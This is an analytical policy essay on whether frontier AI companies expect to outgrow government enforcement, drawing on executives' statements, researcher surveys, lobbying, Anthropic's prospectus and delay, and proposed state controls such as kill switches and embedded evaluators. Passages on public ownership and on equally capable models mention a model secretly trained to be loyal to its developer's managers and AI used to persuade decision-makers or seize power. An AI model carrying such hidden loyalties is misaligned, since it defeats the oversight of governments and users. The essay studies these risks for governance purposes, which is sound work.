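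In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Part 2 outlines legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These limits are good evidence that Amodei thinks a fast takeoff is possible, since they would otherwise have little purpose.

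When Amodei writes about a lasting lead, he usually means one held by countries. He argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Amadori and colleagues quote earlier essays in which he hopes that democracies could turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage. An American government with that advantage could more easily punish Anthropic, because it would have Anthropic's technology as well as its own police and courts.

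In September, Amodei said it had always been "very strange" that a private company was building AI. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, reports that he suggested joint governance rather than sole government control. These remarks are about who ought to control AI. They suggest that he is already uncomfortable with the companies' power, but someone who expected companies to be stronger than governments would have little reason to argue against sole government control.

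Altman gave a similar warning the same month. Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that he named losing control of AI and concentrating too much power as the main dangers, and that he welcomed a federal safety framework. Power could become concentrated in a company, a government or an alliance between them. Altman takes the danger seriously, but nothing in his warning suggests that he expects OpenAI to escape American law.

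*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* quotes Altman as saying on another occasion that after AGI, the world "mostly goes on in mostly the same way", only with faster growth. If he meant this literally, he expected courts and regulators to continue operating too. The paper contrasts the remark with his assurances to investors of large returns once the technology is fully developed.

Chan and colleagues make a stronger claim about power in a paper on an intelligence explosion. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that the existing checks on power depend on no actor being far cleverer and more effective than the rest. If an intelligence explosion gave one actor that advantage, those checks, including the ones between states and companies, could fail. For example, someone with secret access to the best systems could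 use them to persuade key decision-makers.

This comes closer than Altman's warning to saying that a company could escape the state's reach. But the authors present it as an uncertain danger, and most of them work outside the frontier developers. They also think the spread of AI to others might preserve the existing checks. They list the time needed to comply with regulation among the things that could slow progress even after AI becomes superhuman, which suggests they aren't confident that regulators will have lost their authority by then.

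### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and China

Leaders of the other large developers have left less evidence of whether they expect to outgrow the state. The talk that DeepMind might create a dictatorship came from its competitors. Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind has said that AI is helping to build its successors, though his colleagues' measurements showed no significant acceleration. Both are evidence about how fast takeoff will be, but they don't show whether Google expects to outgrow a government.

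Amadori and colleagues cite a news report that Meta has created a laboratory to pursue superintelligence, and another report that the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba calls AGI its primary objective. A company can pursue superintelligence without expecting to build it first, let alone to become stronger than its government.

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. His emails from a 2017 negotiation show that he thought control of an AI company might matter enormously and that he wanted a large share of it. The emails are too old to show what xAI expects now, and his view of a company's prospects changed completely within a few months of the negotiation.

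Chinese developers seem to discuss these scenarios less. Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, surveys essays by leaders of American laboratories who fear losing control of AI and want the government to act as a gatekeeper. He concludes that China is not producing such essays and is concentrating on releasing products. A professor in China, interviewed for another study, similarly described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and mainly interested in making money. If that is right, few of them expect to outgrow the state. But a Chinese executive who did expect it would have good reasons not to say so, and neither source had access to what executives say in private.

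### What researchers and staff say

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier developers and four had done so before. The rest came mainly from universities and other companies.

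The researchers answered open questions, such as whether they expected an intelligence explosion and what risks they saw in automating AI research. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though in 16 interviews researchers raised some technical doubts about explosive growth.

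Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Staff said they regularly discussed recursive improvement internally, with their leaders' encouragement. One said that people inside the companies had seen earlier sceptical arguments proved wrong. Others pointed out that strong believers are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have to impress investors.

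Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. The most common reason for secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was to preserve a competitive advantage. Participants in ten interviews cited the need for revenue and investment as a reason to release models. One startup founder said the laboratories need to raise another $20bn every year, so they have to show growth.

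The paper's abstract lists power concentration among the concerns participants raised most often, but according to the detailed results, it came up in only six of the 25 interviews. Eighteen participants said automated research makes other AI risks worse, and 17 feared that society would adapt too slowly. The paper describes the concern about power as one company, nation or group speeding up its research until nobody else can catch up. One former employee of a frontier developer thought the first to do this could gain permanent control over the future of AI development. This belief is mostly about rivals, though permanent control might well require resisting governments too.

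Participants in seven interviews raised the possibility that the government would step in. A researcher at a frontier developer expected that if a company tried to keep such systems to itself, the American government would intervene and "the FBI would raid them". The researcher evidently thought the company would still be within the state's reach. Other participants expected slower measures, such as compulsory testing and access for government agencies.

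Some participants doubted that governments could enforce particular rules. One employee of a frontier developer thought that verifying compliance with a limit on self-improvement would be "a nightmare". Others thought enforcement would probably require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. These doubts concern whether officials could detect a violation or would be right to look for one, so they would lower *p*, the chance of punishment, without raising *q*.

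None of the 14 main questions was about whether a company might outgrow the state. Even if all seven current employees had been asked and had said no, their answers would have been weak evidence that few staff believed this. If 35 percent of all staff held the belief, a random sample of seven would still have about a 5 percent chance of including none of them. This sample was not random, and fewer than one in seven of the people invited agreed to take part.

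More recent surveys have larger samples but concern other questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. They might want a slowdown because they fear accidents, unemployment or companies with too much power, so this figure does not show what they expect to happen to the state.

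In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported foreign-policy experts' predictions of how AI and its governance would affect the global order in 2035. Almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep pace and that AI laboratories were already gaining power relative to the public sector. But a laboratory can gain much more power relative to a government and still have to pay its fines. The survey also reports the views of outsiders, which developers may not share.

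In 2023, AI Impacts conducted the best-known older survey, which covered 2,778 AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that the median estimate was a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. They warn that the wording of such questions can change the answers substantially.

Respondents to that survey estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 people who answered. A company that merely escaped its regulators would not count as either outcome. Even an AI-backed dictatorship might not count, if the respondent saw the dictator's supporters as part of an empowered human species.

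None of these surveys included a question about outgrowing the state. Researchers could ask developers, "What is the chance that, five years from now, no government could make your company pay a large fine?" The answer would be a direct estimate of *q*. Asking the same about a fine due in one year would show whether faster enforcement could restore deterrence.

### How far to trust what developers say

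Developers have reasons to misstate their expectations, and those reasons vary by audience. Investors want to hear that a company will lead and that rivals won't catch up, so pitches tend to exaggerate both. Officials and the public want to hear that the company is responsible and will obey the law. An executive who believes the company will outgrow the state has good reason to keep quiet, because that belief would alarm all three.

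Public silence is weak evidence that an AI executive does not expect to outgrow the state. Suppose the initial chance that a particular executive expects this is 20 percent. If someone with that expectation would keep quiet about it in public 95 percent of the time, public silence lowers the estimate only to about 19 percent. Private emails are more informative. If the same person would leave it out of them only half the time, finding no mention of it there lowers the estimate from 20 percent to about 11 percent. These probabilities are hypothetical, but they show why a few frank emails from 2017 may deserve more weight than many polished essays, at least as evidence about the people who wrote them at the time.

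Statements that go against a company's interest also deserve extra weight. Amodei gains little with regulators by listing AI companies among the groups that might seize power. But warning about an AI company's power can also advertise its product by implying that it is extraordinary, and rules that Anthropic already follows might burden its competitors more. His proposals are easier to trust where they would place a real burden on Anthropic itself.

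Staff's views are also an imperfect guide to their leaders' views. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 percent or more. Worried researchers may work for executives who are more confident, or for executives who worry just as much but fear losing to a rival. The *q* that matters is that of the few people who decide whether to take a legal risk, and their view of the state may be entirely different from that of either group.

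## Whether developers act as if future rules will bind them

Lobbying campaigns, share sales and product delays may show more clearly than executives' statements whether a developer expects governments to be able to enforce their rules. Executives can tailor what they say to each audience, but these actions cost money.

A developer sure it would outgrow the state within a few years would spend little on shaping laws that take effect after that. It would ignore lawsuits that might not reach court until the 2030s, and it would hide its progress to keep officials from stepping in first. A developer that expected to remain governed would do the opposite in each case.

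The companies seem to act more like developers that expect to remain governed. But a developer that expects to escape government control in 2030 would still be subject to it until then, so it might behave in much the same way for the next few years.

### Spending on lobbyists

The two largest specialist AI companies have quickly increased their federal lobbying, though from a low base. The figures below come from Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

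| Company | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.36m | $1.56m |
| OpenAI | $0.56m | $1.0m |
| Alphabet, including Google | about $3.7m | $4.1m |
| Meta | about $8.0m | $7.1m |

Anthropic spent $1.97m on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.2m, both records, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's total for the first half of the year exceeded the $3.1m it spent in all of 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, Washington lobbyists received almost $130m for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.

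POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports another spike in lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. If spending rises when a law becomes more likely, the companies presumably think the law would affect them. Meta is an exception to the pattern. It spent less that quarter than in the first, though its $5.9m was still the most of any large technology company, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Meta and Google also lobby on many matters besides AI, so their totals are weak evidence of what they expect from AI law.

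These sums are also tiny for the companies paying them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8bn. Lobbying at $2m a quarter is about 0.01% of that, so a company might spend it even if it thought it had little chance of benefiting.

### Spending on elections

Companies have put far more into the 2026 midterm elections. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted more than $190m from the industry by the spring. The money went to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

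Anthropic gave $40m to Public First Action (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*), more than eleven times what it spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. Groups affiliated with Anthropic organised a $10m effort to support the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future, a super PAC linked to OpenAI, attacked him, and he lost to another Democrat.

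This spending gives a rough idea of how long the donors expect Congress to matter. A member of the House elected in November 2026 serves from January 2027 to January 2029. A company confident of escaping the state by the end of 2027 would get at most a year's use from the money. The donations therefore suggest that the donors expect federal law to matter until 2028 or so, but they don't show what the donors expect for 2032.

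### Why lobbying is ambiguous

Suppose a proposed law would cost a developer $500m a year, and a lobbying effort costing $7m, about what Anthropic would spend in a year at its recent rate, would make the law one percentage point less likely. If the developer expects the state to be able to enforce the law for ten years, the effort saves it an expected

0.01 × $500m × 10 = $50m

If the developer expects to escape regulation after three years, the saving falls to $15m, still twice the cost. Lobbying stops being worthwhile only if the developer expects to escape within about 17 months. A developer that lobbies hard may therefore care only about the rules that will bind it before takeoff.

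Knowing which rules a company lobbies about would be more revealing. A developer that expected to escape in three years would care about export controls and testing requirements that apply next year, but not much about a law that let victims sue twenty years after an accident. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists concentrated on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). All three could affect the company soon, so this lobbying makes sense whether or not Anthropic expects to outgrow the state.

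Asking for regulation is no easier to interpret than opposing it. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat whom Earle quotes, says a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Regulation does this only if the state can make competitors obey. But even a developer that hoped to outgrow the state would want its rivals held back in the years before takeoff, especially if it thought it could comply more cheaply than they could.

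### The laws companies supported and opposed

In July 2024, Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California bill that was eventually vetoed. It later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing (2026) calls far weaker in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. For a model that cost $1bn in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100m, or 10 percent of that cost, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1m.

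A company that thought no state would ever collect either fine would have had no reason to prefer the smaller one. Anthropic's preference therefore suggests that, at least in 2024, it took the possibility of a large penalty seriously. This evidence is weak because the bills differed in much more than their fines, and SB 1047 could have imposed costs within a year or two.

Lansing also cites a Politico report that Anthropic has been quietly promoting its own federal bill. The bill would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Such an order would take effect at once, so it would deter even a developer that expected to escape a fine. But a ban on release would not stop a company from using the model internally, which is how a developer would be most likely to build a lead.

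Amodei's published proposals go further. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wants the government to be able to block the training of models, as well as their deployment, if capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A developer planning to outgrow the state would be foolish to propose this unless it was sure Congress would refuse. But Congress may well refuse, and a company gets some credit for asking either way.

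The contest over Bores is more informative about opponents of regulation. The RAISE Act had already passed, and its largest fines are trivial for a frontier developer, so attacking Bores, its sponsor, would make more sense as a warning to other legislators considering stricter laws. If that was the purpose, the donors expected those laws to be enforceable too.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company has to file a prospectus, called an S-1, that describes the main risks to its business. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and began trading on November 19, after a share sale that raised $81bn.

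The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 take up about 94 of its roughly 300 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400, so the way lawyers now write these documents may explain much of the length.

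Anthropic treats governments as a serious threat to its business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company tells investors officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse than its rivals in government contracts and visa decisions. The company also lists a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, possible export controls and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Nolan adds nationalisation to the list. A company about to outgrow the American government would have little to fear from most of these threats after the next few years.

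Anthropic also admits, in a passage that Lansing quotes, that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny and could continue to do so, while less transparent competitors avoid this. It still discloses a lot, including that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. A developer would not behave this way if its main aim were to keep officials calm until it was too late for them to act, though it may do so if it wants investors to believe in its technology.

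The prospectus combines two expectations that are in tension, according to the argument. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. But Anthropic also warns about regulation as if the government will keep its authority. Someone who believed both would expect a fast takeoff but a low *q*.

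A prospectus is still an unreliable guide to private beliefs. Investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, so its lawyers include anything plausible. They would be unlikely to add that the company might become too strong for the courts, even if the founders thought so. The Securities Act of 1933 gives investors at most three years after an offering to sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic would have reason to be careful even if it expected courts to lose their power over it after that.

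Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident bears more directly on distant liability. It shows that the company has considered liability claims of that size. But a developer that is judgment proof in Shavell's sense, meaning it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, could still take too many risks without doubting the state's power to enforce its rules.

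### Planning for a revolt after a catastrophe

On October 9, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her they expected an event of this kind within six to twelve months.

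The executives expected the public and politicians to turn against them. According to Curi, they assumed Democrats would gain power in the midterms and move fast to shut AI down. They believed regulation had no chance of passing before a catastrophe. But they wanted to shape the laws politicians would turn to afterwards, and were concentrating on educating members of Congress. OpenAI replied that it rehearses a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

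People who plan for a political revolt presumably think it could hurt them, so the report suggests that these executives expect the state to remain able to punish their companies. Curi lists several obstacles to a shutdown: Congress might not understand the technology, a slowdown could damage a fragile economy, and anyone can already download powerful open-weight models. The list doesn't include the possibility that a company could disobey, which also suggests that the executives expect the state to keep this power. However, executives who did expect to disobey probably wouldn't tell a reporter.

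The timing limits what the story can show. If the executives expect a disaster by late 2027, they are planning for a government crackdown soon after, and may have no view about whether a fine could be collected in 2032. A developer that hoped to outgrow the state in 2029 would have even more reason to prepare for a crackdown, because a shutdown in 2027 would end its chances.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

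In November 2026 Anthropic gave up development time, which was more valuable than lobbying money. Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model.

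Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). It has let outside evaluators work inside the company as well.

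*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be almost half of it.

The delay may slow the field as a whole much less, because Anthropic's rivals are not obliged to wait. A rival could use the six weeks to catch up or pull ahead.

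Critics think such steps mainly serve the company. After Amodei's September essay, Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) argued that all his proposals benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but observed that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic's shares rose when it announced the delay (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Investors evidently expected the delay to cost the company little, or thought the goodwill was worth more than the cost.

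The delay counts against one prediction the critics might have made, that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. In late October, Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying this, except that Anthropic would admit evaluators regardless. A month later, Anthropic delayed training by six weeks on its own, a modest sacrifice but one it made before any law required it.

Even a large sacrifice would be weak evidence about *q*. A company might delay because it fears regulators, because it wants to influence a future law, or because it fears building something it cannot control. In the last case, it would delay even if it was certain that no government could punish it. Amodei described the measures as first steps towards following the legislation he proposes. Maxwell and colleagues modelled polluting firms that also acted before a law was passed, but those firms were trying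 to make a law unnecessary.

### Other explanations for taking risks

Companies continue to develop AI that their own staff call dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Expecting to escape the state could explain why companies continue, but so could several more ordinary causes.

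Competition is probably the most important reason developers take risks. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) compares AI development to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down but any company that slows down alone may fall behind. A developer that takes risks for this reason should want a rule that binds it and its rivals equally. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in capability. Anthropic tells investors that the rules it advocates would apply to it too and could slow its growth. A developer relying on escaping state control would have less reason to accept limits on itself, unless it expected to evade them.

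Small penalties, such as California's $1m maximum, would produce the same behaviour whatever a developer believed about takeoff. A legislature could test this explanation by raising the fine. If developers then became much more careful, they must have expected the state to be able to collect it.

Slow legislatures have a similar effect. Executives who believe that no law can pass this year can disregard the threat of one for now, while still believing that a law would bind them once passed. They are making a judgment about political will. The rise in lobbying as regulation became more likely fits this explanation well, because companies that expected to be beyond the law would have had less reason to react.

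Some leaders may also sincerely believe the world is safer if their own company is ahead. Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that the laboratories race because they fear each other, and that each chief executive thinks of himself as "the safe pair of hands". In Amodei's more careful version of this reasoning, a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He says this works better if the company leads, but acknowledges that leading also accelerates the whole field.

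A fine is a poor deterrent for an executive who believes that a careless rival would cause a catastrophe if it took the lead. That executive may accept a $10bn penalty, fully expecting to pay it, to stay ahead. They would respond to a rule that also restrained the rival, but not to a larger fine on their own company. Faster enforcement would not help much either, though it could restore deterrence for a developer that expected to escape the penalty.

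## How a state could show that it will keep its authority

A government facing a developer that expects to outgrow it has two options. It can try to lower *q*, the developer's estimate of the chance that no state will be able to enforce a penalty when it falls due. Or it can leave *q* unchanged and impose the consequences before the developer expects to be able to escape them.

### Why announcements persuade so little

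Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that carrying out a threat often hurts the side that made it, so the other side has reason to suspect a bluff. The side making the threat can address this by giving up the option of backing down. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy that sees the fire knows the army will fight.

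Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways a government can make a threat believable. It can sink costs, for example by paying to move troops to a border, or it can tie its hands by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. A government that was bluffing would be less willing to do either. A government can also demonstrate a capability directly, for example by testing a nuclear weapon.

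Sinking costs and tying hands mainly show that a government is willing to act, but the developer in this argument doubts that the state will be able to. If a president staked their career on punishing careless developers, the developer could believe the president was sincere and still expect the attempt to fail. Spending money has the same weakness unless it buys something useful, because a state that will lose its authority in 2030 can waste $10bn in 2027 as easily as one that will keep it.

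In Fearon's models, a government knows its own resolve and tries to convey it. But no government knows whether it will still be able to control an AI company in 2030, and the company may be better placed to guess because it has seen its own unreleased systems. Since the government has little private knowledge to reveal, it does better to build the capacity it will need where developers can see it.

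Suppose a developer gives its government a 50 percent chance of keeping its authority for five years, and the government then announces that it will. If 90 percent of governments that will keep their authority would make this announcement, and 80 percent of those that will lose it would too, the developer's estimate rises only to 53 percent. If the government instead does something difficult that 60 percent of lasting governments could manage but only 10 percent of the others could, the estimate rises to 86 percent. With a $10bn fine and a one-in-five chance of punishment if the government keeps its authority, the expected penalty is about $1.06bn after the announcement and $1.71bn after the demonstration.

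The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 is close to a pure announcement, because a government about to lose control of these companies could have signed it just as easily. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had already told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency commitments go only as far as the companies allow.

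### Chips, power and data centres

AI systems need computers and electricity, and officials can reach both. A government could keep a register of who holds large numbers of advanced chips, install switches that let officials disconnect a data centre from the grid, and practise using them. A developer that watched officials disconnect one of its sites within an hour would have good evidence of what they could do.

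Evidence from a drill would soon go out of date. A drill in 2027 would show what the state can do that year, but the developer's doubt is about 2030. The government would have to repeat the drill as the technology changed, and a failed drill would confirm the doubt.

Physical control also fails if the developer has its own generators or has copied its models to data centres abroad. Officials will also hesitate to disconnect the developer's machines if hospitals or air defences run on them. A government could avoid this second problem by keeping essential services on separate systems from another supplier. This is expensive, but it would let the government disconnect the developer without interrupting those services.

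The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, takes a weaker approach. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. But the developer would control the switch. That arrangement works in an accident, when the company and the government both want the model off. Because a company that has decided to disobey could refuse to use the switch, the bill would barely lower *q* unless officials had their own.

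### Models as capable as the developer's own

A government could require a developer to hand over each new model on the day the developer's own staff start using it. Officials could then use the model to protect government networks, and would know how fast the developer was advancing. The developer would learn that it could not surprise the state with a new capability.

A government that gets its AI capability from the leading company depends on that company. Running the model on government computers stops the company from switching it off remotely, but does not remove a secret loyalty already trained into the model. The government could check the model's work with a rival's model, or build one itself. Either model would probably be less capable than the leader's, so officials would have to choose between the best defence and the most trustworthy one. That choice gets harder as the leader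 moves further ahead.

A state with access to the same model as the company can still have less power if it can run fewer copies. If the company has enough chips to run a million copies and the state can run ten thousand, the company has a hundred times the workforce. Equal access therefore lowers *q* much more when the state also has plenty of computing power.

### Evaluators inside the companies

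Anthropic has voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei notes that the White House accord encourages similar steps across the industry. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors were one of the most promising suggestions and that legislation should require them at every company.

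Evaluators shorten the delay between an offence and its discovery, and make discovery more likely. They also affect *q* indirectly. A developer can outgrow the state unnoticed only if officials underestimate its progress, and an evaluator who sits in on research meetings makes that mistake much less likely. The developer then has to allow for the government acting early.

An evaluator can report a problem but cannot stop it. If access is voluntary, the developer can withdraw it when evaluation matters most. Evaluators may also come to rely on the developer's own AI to read the millions of lines of code that other AI systems have written.

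The size and skill of a regulator's staff also matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a blueprint for testing models before release, and observes that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency doing the work. In the United States that agency is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The blueprint assumes that private assessors will do the testing, but the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier laboratories.

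### Emergency powers authorised in advance

If a legislature authorises emergency orders before a crisis, officials don't have to wait for a new law during one. This shortens the delay more than any other instrument. At the continuous rate of 20 percent a year in the earlier example, *q* falls from 63 percent for a penalty five years away to about 0.4 percent for an order that takes effect in a week.

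An emergency law works best together with physical control, because officials may have the power to issue an order but no way to enforce it. Such a law also leaves much careless behaviour unpunished, because officials would use a halting order only against a model that looked dangerous. A developer that skipped its tests and was lucky would lose nothing. And if officials could halt a company for any reason, the company would gain little by being careful.

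### Executives who pay personally

A law could make executives personally liable for reckless decisions, with prison as the most serious penalty. An executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, and officials can arrest a person even when they would hesitate to shut down a data centre.

A long prison sentence is less of a deterrent to someone who expects the state to lose its authority, because that person also expects to be released when it does. At the same continuous rate of 20 percent a year, someone who starts a ten-year sentence today can expect to serve 4.3 years. If the sentence starts only after a five-year court case, the figure falls to about 1.6 years. Personal liability therefore works best when cases are quick. A law that suspended an executive from running the company as soon as an independent investigation found evidence of recklessness would take effect sooner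 than prison, though it would also punish some innocent people.

### Money collected before the risk

A refundable security deposit can deter a developer that expects to outgrow the state, but only if the government decides quickly whether to return the money. If evaluators reviewed the developer's conduct every month and returned one-twelfth of a yearly deposit after each good review, the developer would never be more than a month from its next gain or loss.

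A non-refundable charge is simpler. The government could collect $50m for every month in which the developer has not completed the $0.5bn safety step. After ten months the developer would have paid as much as the step costs, while the state was plainly still in charge. A compulsory insurer could do the same by raising the premium each month.

None of this changes *q*, and it doesn't need to. The weakness is that the price is hard to set, because officials or insurers have to judge how dangerous a developer's conduct is before any harm occurs. A developer that expects a trillion-dollar advantage might also willingly pay $50m a month.

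### Public ownership

The government could also own all or part of a developer. With a controlling stake, it could appoint the board, see every model and keep the profits. Private owners could then no longer expect to outgrow the state, because the company's strength would belong to the state.

A fine on a state-owned company moves money from one part of the government to another. Ministers racing a foreign rival might take the same risks as private executives, with nobody above them to impose a penalty. The company's managers would also still know far more about its systems than ministers did. If the managers trained a model to be secretly loyal to them, the government could be as helpless as if it were only a customer.

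The table compares the instruments by how each one would restore the weight of a penalty.

| Instrument | Lowers *q*? | Shortens the delay? | Collects in advance? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over chips and power | Yes | Yes | No | Essential services run on the same machines |
| Equally capable models | Yes | No | No | The state depends on the supplier |
| Embedded evaluators | Indirectly | Yes | No | They can report but not compel |
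| Emergency powers | Not alone | Yes | No | Nobody can enforce the order, or officials abuse it |
| Executives' liability | No | Only with quick cases | No | Long sentences lose weight |
| Deposits | No | If reviews are frequent | Partly | The developer expects to recover the money anyway |
| Monthly charges or premiums | No | Yes | Yes | The price is too low |
| Public ownership | For private owners | Yes | No | Nobody can punish the state's own carelessness |

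### Radical Optionality

*Radical Optionality*, by the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026), offers the most general plan for building this capacity. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They think transformative AI, with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution, could arrive within ten years. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible laws also take years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

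Winter and Bullock propose that governments commit almost unlimited money and effort to preparation. They argue that when the stakes are this high, even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless is worth paying for. In Fearon's terms, this spending is a sunk-cost signal, but it also buys capacity that a developer can see.

Much of the plan would have companies report sensitive details to a federal office, publish the rest, and submit to audits. A Biden-era proposal would have required little more than an email to the government every few months from each of about five companies. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A requirement that the next president can cancel is weak evidence that the state will keep its authority. A statute is better evidence, but statutes are slow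 to obtain, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

Winter and Bullock also want to protect employees who warn the government. California's SB 53 protects only staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks. A proposed federal law would cover anyone who reports a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. Such protection would make it harder for a developer to keep a powerful model secret.

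The British AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of CAISI, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little. They suggest that the American government also create a reserve corps of private-sector experts it could call on in an emergency.

Laws can fall behind the technology even if the state keeps up with it. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100m to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6m on the final training run of the base model behind a leading system. Winter and Bullock propose letting an agency update such definitions without a new law.

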